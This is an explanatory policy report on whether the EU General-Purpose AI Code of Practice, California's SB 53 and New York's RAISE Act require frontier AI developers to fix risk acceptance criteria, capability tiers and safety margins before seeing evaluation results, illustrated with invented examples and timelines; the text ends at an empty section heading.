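# Legal and code-of-practice duties to define AI risk acceptance criteria in advance

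## What it means to set a risk acceptance criterion in advance

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated rule for deciding whether the risk from an AI model is acceptable. Companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and then decide whether to release them. A company sets its criterion in advance when it writes down and dates the rule before it knows the test results it will apply the rule to.

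Three instruments are relevant to this practice: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). All three concern documents in which a developer describes how it manages very large risks, and all three mention thresholds or tiers. This does not settle whether any of them requires a developer to commit to a criterion before it has the test results.

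The documents are older than the laws. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and first proposed the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, but by December 2025 only twelve had done so.

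### From a test to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three examples of methods. A benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red teaming, people try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. A human uplift study compares how well people manage a task with and without the model's help. Developers often combine these methods. METR reports that when Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark.

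A result on such a test does not by itself establish how large the risk is. A model that answers hard biology questions well has knowledge, but the danger also depends on who can use the model, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards hold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out four steps for getting from a test result to a statement about risk. The Code concerns "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

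1. The developer identifies the systemic risks that could come from the model.
2. It analyses each one. Test results go in here, together with evidence that does not come from the model, such as scientific literature and records of past incidents. The developer also models how a harmful scenario might unfold, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable.
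4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes back to step 1.

The acceptance criterion is applied at step 3. The Code treats the decision about release as a separate, later step. In the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories first determine whether the risks are acceptable and then decide, on that basis, whether to proceed. The result, the verdict on acceptability and the decision to proceed are therefore distinct, and a developer can be precise about one while leaving the next open.

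### Four things called a threshold

The simplest kind of threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The two American laws set their thresholds at 10^26. These figures determine which developers have duties, but they aren't criteria for whether a given model is safe enough to release.

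A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says that more safeguards or a different decision are required. Most developers describe that level in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is met when a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. Somebody still has to decide, once the results are in, how much help is meaningful or significant. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds give useful flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young.

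A score on a named test is more definite, because "60% on this benchmark" means the same thing to the developer and to an outsider with the same test. METR identifies xAI and Magic as the two companies whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But a score measures real-world capability only indirectly. A model could pass a written biology test and be useless in a laboratory, or fail the test because the testers prompted it badly.

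Finally, "threshold" can mean an acceptable level of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An invented example is "less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills 1,000 people". The American laws contain something that looks similar. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition quantifies severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". It also identifies the risks the law covers, and a developer could adopt it word for word without saying how much of that risk it will accept.

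A score is evidence about a capability, and a capability is one of several inputs to a risk. So a developer may publish a score, or a description in words, without saying what level of risk it tolerates. CSET points out that the Code leaves that level to the developer.

### Why the order matters, and five questions to ask

The basic reason to set a criterion in advance is that by the time a developer has results, it has paid for the training run and may have customers waiting, so it has an interest in the outcome. CSET argues that predefined criteria ensure developers "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions", and adds that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. This argument is based on incentives, and CSET does not document a case of a developer changing its own criterion. CSET also says the Code requires criteria "defined preemptively",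 but that is its reading and needs checking against the Code's wording.

A criterion written early may be a bad one. The test may turn out to be too easy, or the serious danger may lie in an ability that nobody thought to measure. A developer that could never revise its criteria would be stuck with first guesses that soon go out of date. This is a reason to let developers change their criteria openly, recording the date and reason for each change, but not to let them wait for the results before writing any.

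Five questions follow from this. They can be asked directly about a developer's document, but for a law they become questions about what the law requires the developer to do.

1. **Has the developer named what it will observe?** "Biological risk" is a topic. The score on a particular test, run under stated conditions, is an observation.
2. **Has it stated which result changes the verdict?** This can be a number, but a careful description of a result also counts if two informed people would usually agree on whether it had occurred.
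3. **Has it stated what follows?** The consequence might be extra safeguards, a delay or a halt. Thresholds and consequences do not always come together: in METR's count, Magic's policy has capability thresholds but no condition for halting deployment (it has one for halting development), while Naver's has a condition for halting deployment and no capability thresholds.
4. **Does the text carry a date earlier than the results?** The relevant results are the ones to which the developer applies the rule.
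5. **Has the developer stated how it may change the rule?** A reader should be able to find out who can change it, whether the developer must give reasons, and whether the old version stays on record.

A risk acceptance criterion set in advance needs both specific content and a reliable date. No test result could contradict a company's promise never to release a model with unacceptable risk, even if the company made that promise years ago. The date matters because, without it, someone may have chosen a precise number to fit the result.

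### Before testing, before release, after release

"In advance" means before a particular event, and people choose at least two different events. The stricter reading requires a developer to set its criterion before testing, so it cannot have fitted the criterion to the results.

In practice, developers test a model over months. Signatories of the European Commission's Code run lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life, as well as a full assessment before the model goes on the market. A developer that writes a rule after seeing an early version of its model score 52% does so before the final results, but with a fair idea of what they will be. Most frameworks also cover successive models. If a developer writes a rule after testing one model and before testing its successor, the rule was set in advance only for the successor.

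Setting a criterion before release is a much weaker condition than setting it before testing. A developer that finishes its tests on Monday, writes its criterion on Wednesday and releases the model on Friday meets the weaker condition, even though it knew every test result when it wrote the criterion. The distinction matters for reading the laws because legal deadlines tend to be tied to release, which outsiders can see, and much less to testing, which they usually can't.

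A criterion written after a model's release cannot have governed that release, but it can still be set before later results, such as those from monitoring how people use the model or from a serious incident.

### An invented example

The company, the test and every number in this example are invented, but two of the terms come from the Code. A systemic risk tier is a level of systemic risk that a developer defines in its own framework, at least partly by what a model can do. A safety margin is the allowance a developer makes for error and change when it applies its criteria.

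On 1 March a developer publishes a framework under which a model reaches the biology tier when it scores 60% on a specified test of 200 questions. The developer applies a safety margin of 10 points, so if a model scores 50% or more, the developer will not release it until it has added a listed set of safeguards and assessed the risk again. The developer may amend the rule only in a new dated version that gives reasons. In May it runs the test, and the model scores 54%.

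Since 54% is above 50%, the developer treats the tier as reached, holds the release and adds the safeguards. It does so even though the model fell short of 60%, because the margin exists for such cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's margins allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people may get around. Sampling error alone would justify some margin here. On 200 questions, a score of 54% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 61%, which includes 60%.

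Now suppose the March framework only promised to "define appropriate thresholds", and the developer chose the numbers in May, when it already knew the 54% figure.

| What the developer chooses after seeing 54% | Point of action | Verdict and decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tier at 60%, margin of 10 points | 50% | Tier reached: hold the release |
| Tier at 60%, margin of 5 points | 55% | Tier not reached: release |
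| Tier at 60%, no margin | 60% | Tier not reached: release |
| Tier at 70%, margin of 10 points | 60% | Tier not reached: release |
| Tier at 60%, margin of 10 points, but existing safeguards count as sufficient | 50% | Tier reached: release anyway |
| A different test, because written questions reveal little about laboratory work | Not yet known | Open |

With the tier at 60%, any margin smaller than 6 points clears the model. A competent scientist could defend each of these choices in good faith, but an outsider who reads only the finished document cannot tell whether the developer chose the number because of the argument or because of the result. In March, the developer had to choose between 5 and 10 points without knowing the result, and risked letting a dangerous model through if the margin was too small or delaying a harmless one if it was too large. By May, the developer knows that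 5 points will clear the model and 10 will not.

Fixing only part of a rule in advance leaves much the same room for discretion. If the March text had set the tier at 60% but promised only an "appropriate" margin, a score of 54% would still have supported either verdict.

The full rule also lets the developer correct a mistake. If the developer found in May that the test questions had leaked into the training data and inflated the score, it could issue a new version and explain why. Readers would see that the change came after the 54% result and could judge the explanation with that in mind.

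### Whom the three instruments bind

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Since when | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk: the AI Act presumes this above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act duties behind it apply from 2 August 2025 | Yes, but the AI Act duties are not |
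| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations; the duty to publish a framework binds only those that, together with affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers that meet the same compute test, with the same revenue test for the duty to publish a framework; only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |

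The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with acceptance criteria. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to CSET. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

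The legal benefit of signing the Code is a little less certain. CSET describes it as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

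Under the American laws, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish some basic information about each new model. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a frontier AI framework, which contains the thresholds. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 1 January 2026 as the date California's SB 53 takes effect. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's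 law.

A threshold of 10^25 operations covers many more models than one of 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026 that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the American laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too narrow, because both statutes count the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and they also cover developers that have started but not finished training a model of that size.

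## What the EU Code of Practice requires the criteria to contain

The acceptance criteria, the tiers and the safety margin all come from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. In the European Commission's text, the chapter has ten commitments, most with several measures. Commitment 4, on risk acceptance, gives Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act as its legal basis. That article obliges the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it contains no test for when the developer has done enough, and the Act does not mention acceptance criteria.

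### What signing the Code changes

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. The AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Board, where the member states sit, assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that this Code is adequate, so signatories may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. Many of them probably have no model to which the clauses on acceptance apply, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

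The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) sets out the terms of signing the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to show compliance with the duties in that chapter. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. The Commission also said it would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if it had not implemented all of them immediately after signing.

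A developer that doesn't sign the Code has no duty to write systemic risk tiers, but it must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet Article 55. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. A non-signatory without acceptance criteria would then have to explain what it uses instead, and it may receive more requests for information than a signatory.

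Falling short of a measure does not automatically put a signatory in breach of the Act, because the Code does not replace Article 55.

### What goes into the Framework

Measure 1.1 lists the contents of the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory describes its risk management. Point (2) of the measure deals with acceptance. Under it, the Framework must contain:

- the acceptance criteria, including any tiers, with a justification and a description of how the developer uses them;
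- a high-level description of the safeguards the developer would need once a model reaches each tier;
- for each risk that has tiers, an estimate of when the developer will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, with the assumptions behind the estimate;
- a description of whether governments or other outside parties influence the decision to proceed and, if they do, by what process.

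Separate clauses govern when the developer must finish this document and how it may revise it.

Measure 4.1 then sets three conditions for the tiers. The developer must define them in terms of what a model can do. It may add other elements, such as estimates of risk or the model's propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving people), but it cannot build a tier from these alone. The tiers must also be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

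This last condition means that a developer must always have defined a tier that its current model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public template for developers to adapt, illustrates this. The August 2025 version had a single tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer whose model could already do that would have had no unreached tier. The November 2025 version has a second tier at 40 hours. The Code sets no limit on how far ahead the next tier may be, so a developer could satisfy this condition with a tier that its models will not reach for many years.

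The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, since risks that are tolerable individually may be intolerable together. The Code does not prescribe a method for adding them up. One of the options METR lists is an explicit ceiling, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Finally, the developer must justify its claim that using the tiers in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's text is close to circular on this point. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but it has no entry for "acceptable", so the developer chooses the level of risk and then argues for it.

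Two other terms limit that choice a little. The tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Framework as a whole must be "state of the art", which means at the forefront of research, governance and technology and beyond accepted best practice. A developer whose tiers were much looser than those of its leading competitors would have trouble meeting that standard, but the comparison would not constrain developers much if all the leading ones wrote loose tiers.

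### Why four risks must have tiers

A signatory has to work out for itself which systemic risks its model poses. It starts from a broad list of examples that includes privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's text adds four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess whatever its own search turns up:

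- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

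Measure 4.1 lets a developer use another kind of acceptance criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of these four. Such a criterion need only be "appropriate", because the conditions about capabilities, measurability and an unreached tier apply only to tiers.

The Code does not explain why it treats the four risks more strictly. A plausible reason is that their danger rises with a model's capabilities. A model that cannot find software vulnerabilities won't help anyone attack a power grid, however many people use it. Discrimination depends much more on who uses the model and for which decisions. Even a weak model can do a lot of harm if a large employer screens applicants with it, so tiers based on capability would be a poor measure of that risk.

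Harmful manipulation fits this reasoning less well because its effects also depend heavily on how many people the model reaches. METR's August template suggests that a tier for this risk is hard to write. For biological and chemical weapons, the template treats a model as reaching the tier if it performs about as well on relevant benchmarks as three named models whose developers had already taken precautions, unless better evidence points the other way. For loss of control, one tier covers models that either succeed half the time at machine learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than double researchers' speed. For harmful manipulation, the template lists several safeguards but leaves the threshold for applying them blank, with a note that the developer should define a measurable tier.

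### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to account for uncertainty about changes in the source of the risk (such as later gains in ability), errors in the assessment, and failures of the safeguards. For assessment errors, the European Commission's text mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a developer whose earlier tests underestimated its models should allow for that.

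A lower threshold for action allows for later gains in the model's ability and for weak testing, but it helps much less with unreliable safeguards. A filter on the model's answers that misses one dangerous request in ten will still miss one in ten after the developer lowers the threshold. The developer needs to account for that uncertainty by adding safeguards or lowering its estimate of how well the existing ones work.

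The Code does not set the size or unit of the margin, and it does not clearly require the figure to appear in the Framework. Measure 7.2 puts the "details of the safety margins" in the Model Report, the report on a particular model that the developer gives to the AI Office. METR's template repeats the three kinds of uncertainty and includes a commitment to margins that are "appropriate for each systemic risk", but it gives no number. An outsider reading a framework written this way could learn where the tier lies but not the point at which the developer would act.

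### Proceeding only if the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.2 contains the firmest rule in Commitment 4. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This covers even a model that the signatory uses internally and never sells. If the risks are not acceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before it proceeds.

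These requirements take effect when the developer itself judges the risk unacceptable. A model can reach a tier without that happening, because the developer may add the safeguards it has listed for that tier and then find the risk acceptable. The rule is therefore only as strict as the developer's criteria. If they are demanding, the developer has committed to stop in some circumstances, but a developer with vague criteria can nearly always find the risk acceptable.

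Some developers want to be able to proceed with a riskier model when a competitor has already released a similar one, arguing that their own model then adds little danger. Measure 4.2 has no exception for such cases, but a developer could write one into its criteria by defining acceptable risk partly in relation to what others have released. Signatories and the AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office said that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, so it evidently does not consider them prohibited. CADE does not report a definition of "exceptional".

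### What "measurable" demands

The glossary of the European Commission's text defines "appropriate", "state of the art" and "near miss", but not "measurable", which can be read strictly or leniently. No clause gives a score, a probability or a number of deaths at which a model reaches a tier.

On the strict reading, a tier is measurable only if the Framework names a test or other observation and the result that counts as reaching the tier. On the lenient reading, the tier need only describe an ability that competent evaluators could look for. The developer may then wait until it tests the model to choose the method and decide whether the results show that the model has reached the tier.

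The strict reading has a good deal of support in the text:

- Measure 4.1 lists "measurable" separately from the condition that developers define tiers by capabilities. If every description of a capability were measurable, the word would add nothing.
- The developer must have a tier that its model has not reached, list safeguards for when a model reaches each tier, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It can do none of these without some way of telling whether a model has reached a tier.
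- A safety margin is room left below a line, which is difficult to leave if nobody has said where the line is.
- Recital (i), one of the introductory statements on how to read the chapter, calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. A tier whose meaning the developer settles once it has the results does little for either.

The lenient reading also has support:

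- Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", and Measure 4.1 lets developers include risk estimates in their tiers.
- The drafters used numbers and scores elsewhere. The glossary describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to EUR 1 million. Appendix 2.2 allows lighter treatment for a model only if, among other things, its benchmark scores are broadly no higher than those of an older model already considered safe. Measure 4.1 has nothing comparable.
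- Measure 3.2 accepts methods such as red teaming and requires some open-ended testing, and these often produce findings that no single score can express.
- A tier can be measurable without the Framework containing the measurement. Measure 1.1 calls only for a "high-level description" of the developer's processes.

Measure 3.4 offers limited support for the argument because it concerns the probability and severity of harm, whereas a tier must be based on capabilities and may include risk estimates only as an addition. Labelling a risk "critical" therefore does not define a tier. The missing numbers are also limited evidence. They show that the drafters did not want to choose the thresholds themselves, but the Code could still require each developer to choose its own.

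The most defensible reading lies between the two: a developer doesn't have to use a number, but it must describe each tier definitely enough that informed evaluators would usually agree on whether a model has reached it. Since the developer must also describe how it will use the tiers, the Framework should include some account of how it will decide. The wording doesn't compel this reading, however, and a developer that defines its tiers only in general terms could reasonably argue that it complies. The AI Office could settle the matter, because recital (i) ties the chapter to the Office's guidance and the European Commission has said that the Office may clarify concepts in the Code.

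### What changed after the third draft

Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission, and the third on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text, published in July, has ten safety commitments, down from sixteen in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the number of commitments alone is a poor guide to how strict they are.

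In the third draft, signatories committed to adopting a Framework that would keep systemic risks "within acceptable levels". In the final version, they commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" Framework. The developer still chooses the acceptable level, but its Framework must now be comparable to the best available practice.

Another change seems to have loosened the duty. An undated Lexis+ news item, from when the Code was still due by 2 May 2025, describes what was probably the third draft, which required developers to separate their tiers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The final text requires a developer to say which safeguards it needs at each tier, but not to label tiers this way or mark any tier as one at which it would stop. METR wrote an early version of its template for the third draft, and the versions based on the final Code still contain the phrase "unacceptable systemic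 risk tier". The practical difference may be modest, since under the draft safeguards could also make an unacceptable risk acceptable. Even so, the labels would have let an outsider see from the Framework alone which tiers the developer considered unacceptable.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March, contains no key performance indicators (figures for checking whether a company has met a commitment) and warns readers not to expect any in the final version. It relies on stronger reporting duties instead.

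The drafters' stated principles partly support each side of the argument about "measurable". The drafters wanted measures specific enough for developers to have "a clear understanding" of how to meet them, which favours the strict reading. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, because a company can satisfy a proxy without reducing the danger. This favours the other reading, since a benchmark score is a proxy for real-world ability. These principles guided the drafting but are not in the final chapter, so they carry limited weight.

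### Drafting a cyber tier

The two tiers below are invented. The more precise one adapts the 40-hour tier in METR's November template and adds a test, a margin and a justification.

> **Precise draft.** A model reaches cyber tier 2 if it solves at least 50% of the 60 challenges in test set X, each of which takes a median human expert about 40 hours. We test the model without safeguards and with the tools and prompts that maximize its performance. We treat a model as having reached the tier once it solves 30%, because new tools may raise its score, our past tests have understated ability by up to 15 points, and safeguards sometimes fail. Our most capable model solves 10%. We judge that a model below this tier cannot run a multi-day attack without expert help. Before we release a model that reaches the tier, we will limit its cyber functions to vetted users, monitor all use for signs of attack,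 and assess the risk again.

> **Vague draft.** A model reaches the high cyber tier if it poses a severe risk of large-scale cyberattacks. We will then apply appropriate safeguards and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Requirement | Precise draft | Vague draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defined by capabilities (Measure 4.1) | Yes: solving cyber challenges | No: defined by the size of the risk |
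| Measurable (Measure 4.1) | Yes: a test, a score and the test conditions | No: nothing to observe |
| A tier the model has not reached (Measure 4.1) | Yes: the current score is 10% | Nobody can tell |
| Safeguards for the tier (Measure 1.1) | Yes: access limits and monitoring | No: only "appropriate safeguards" |
| Justification (Measure 4.1) | Yes, and critics can dispute it | No: it assumes that the developer can recognise acceptable risk |

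An intermediate tier is more likely in practice. The first sentence of METR's eight-hour tier describes a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no greater cost than hiring human experts. This is a real capability, and a developer could list safeguards for it. The sentence would probably satisfy the lenient reading of "measurable" but would fail the strict one, because people could disagree about what counts as damaging and how to compare the costs. METR then gives the eight-hour test, but it warns users of the template that its descriptions do not always show how to measure a tier.

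The precise draft also has problems because, as METR cautions, benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. A model that scored only 10% might still be dangerous if a skilled attacker needed help with just one step. The developer therefore has to justify its tiers as well as make them measurable.

The Code also wouldn't prevent a developer from writing 400 hours where the precise draft has 40. A 400-hour tier would still be based on a capability and be measurable in principle, and it would easily count as a tier the model had not reached. The AI Office could object that the tier was not "appropriate" or was poorly justified, but because the Code sets no figure, the Office would have to argue about how dangerous a model is at 40 hours.

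## When the EU Code of Practice requires the criteria to exist

The acceptance criteria are part of the Safety and Security Framework, so they are due when the Framework is. The Code ties that date to notification and release, and no clause requires a developer to define its tiers before it runs its evaluations. A developer that plans a very large training run should have its criteria months before the final results, but one that crosses the compute threshold late can have its results before its criteria. Any developer may also revise its criteria after the results if it records the change.

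### The two deadlines

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. The glossary in the European Commission's text defines a "confirmed" Framework as one that has the approvals the signatory's own governance procedures require, so confirmation is internal. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework.

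The duty to notify comes from the AI Act, so it also binds developers that haven't signed the Code. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". At present, a model normally meets the condition by reaching 10^25 operations, the level at which it is presumed to have these capabilities.

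Developers usually know well in advance how much computation they will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore advise them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. If it is below, the developer should keep monitoring its use and notify the Commission if it finds that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

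The notification needs to contain only the compute estimate and the method behind it, so a developer can submit it before defining any risk tiers. The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but according to the European Commission, its duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The four-week period runs from the actual notification, even if it is late. A developer that notifies two months late gets two extra months for its Framework under this deadline, but it has broken the Act and may be fined. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, there may be no notification to start the four weeks, so only the deadline before release would apply.

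### A first-time developer

The two companies below are invented. Neither has a Framework at the start of 2027, and both evaluate their models for 20 business days, which Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls appropriate for most risks and methods. One plans a training run above the threshold. The other expects to stay below it, but in June decides to add a round of training that takes it over the threshold that same day.

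| Event | Planned run | Unexpected crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer learns that the model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations | 4 January 2027 | 14 June 2027 |
| Last day to notify the Commission | 18 January | 28 June |
| Last day to confirm the Framework | 15 February | 26 July |
| Full evaluations | 21 June to 16 July | 21 June to 16 July |
| Release | 9 August | 9 August |

The company with the planned run must have defined its tiers 18 weeks before the full evaluations begin. It may already have some idea of the results, since developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller models, but it has to choose its tiers before it has the actual scores.

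The company that crossed the threshold unexpectedly has all its evaluation results on 16 July and has until 26 July to write its tiers. If its model scored 54% on a biology test, the company can decide during those ten days whether 54% is too high and still meet both deadlines. It does not have to repeat the evaluations after confirming the Framework, because Measure 1.2 lets a developer reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The AI Office must have access to the Framework by 2 August, a week before release.

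Companies probably cross the threshold unexpectedly less often than they do knowingly, because they seldom spend that much on computation without a plan. But the number of first-time developers may grow. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

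### A developer that already has a Framework

Suppose a third company confirmed its Framework on 1 June 2026 and otherwise follows the schedule of the planned run. It has met both deadlines before training begins, because the Code refers to "the Framework", a single document that can cover all of a developer's models, and does not require a new confirmation for each model. As long as the company does not change its tiers, they will predate the results.

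Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to change its criteria. A signatory must update its Framework "as appropriate", and each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed. The signatory must also reassess the Framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. One example of such a reason in the European Commission's text is a model that has developed materially different capabilities. A signatory may therefore have to reconsider its Framework just after seeing a surprising test result. This is sensible if the old risk tiers were badly designed, but it also gives the signatory an opportunity to loosen them.

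Suppose the results on 16 July show that the model has reached a tier whose safeguards would take months to build. On 4 August the company confirms a new version of the Framework with a higher tier, and on 9 August it releases the model. The company has until 11 August to show the AI Office the new version.

It's unclear whether this timing complies with the Code. If "the Framework" means the version in force at release, the company should have confirmed the change by 26 July. The glossary's definition of "confirmed" mentions a Framework and "an update thereof" separately, whereas the deadline mentions only the Framework, which suggests updates are exempt. But the deadline would achieve little if a developer could rewrite the document the day before release. Even the stricter reading would allow a change on 26 July, ten days after the results.

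Measure 4.2 is a better basis for arguing against moving the tier, because relaxing the criteria is not among the steps it prescribes for an unacceptable risk. But those steps apply only once the developer has determined that the risk is unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be. A developer that revises the tier before making that determination could say that it never reached that point.

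Developers have even more leeway with new versions of an existing model, because neither Framework deadline appears to apply again. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time. A company that retrains a released model to be much better at hacking has therefore not created a new model. Under Measure 7.6, it must still complete a full risk assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change, but it would apply whatever tiers were in its Framework at that point.

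### When a model passes the highest tier

Measure 4.1(1)(a)(iii) requires a tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the highest tier in its Framework must write a new one. The developer writes this new tier already knowing the model's results.

Adding a higher tier need not weaken the old rule. Suppose the highest tier is the 40-hour cyber tier described earlier, and the new model can solve half the challenges that take an expert 300 hours. The model has reached the 40-hour tier, so the safeguards that the developer listed for that tier still apply, even if the developer adds a tier at 400 hours.

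But safeguards designed for a 40-hour model may be inadequate for a 300-hour one. The new model would need stricter safeguards if the developer added a tier requiring them at 200 hours as well as the one at 400, but not if it added only the 400-hour tier. The Code requires only one unreached tier, so either choice meets that condition, and the developer knows that adding the 200-hour tier would delay the model's release.

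A developer can reduce the problem by writing several tiers ahead. The Code encourages this indirectly, because Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires developers to forecast when their models will reach future tiers. A developer that publishes a 60% chance of passing its top tier by the end of next year can't credibly claim to be surprised if that happens. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies. Once a model is on the market, the developer must use its best efforts to collect relevant information.

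However, a forecast gives a date without defining the tier after next. The recitals treat information that developers submit about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong forecast is not in itself a breach. The reassessment under Measure 1.3 gives developers some reason to define further tiers, because they must consider whether their Framework suits the models they expect to have over the next 12 months. A developer that expects to pass its top tier in that time and has defined nothing beyond it would find it hard to call its Framework adequate.

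The changelog addresses the problem after the fact, by letting a reader of the full Framework see that the 400-hour tier was added after the 300-hour result and judge the reasons given. Having to explain a change may discourage a poorly justified one, but it does not delay the new tier until the next model.

### Rigorous tests without pass marks

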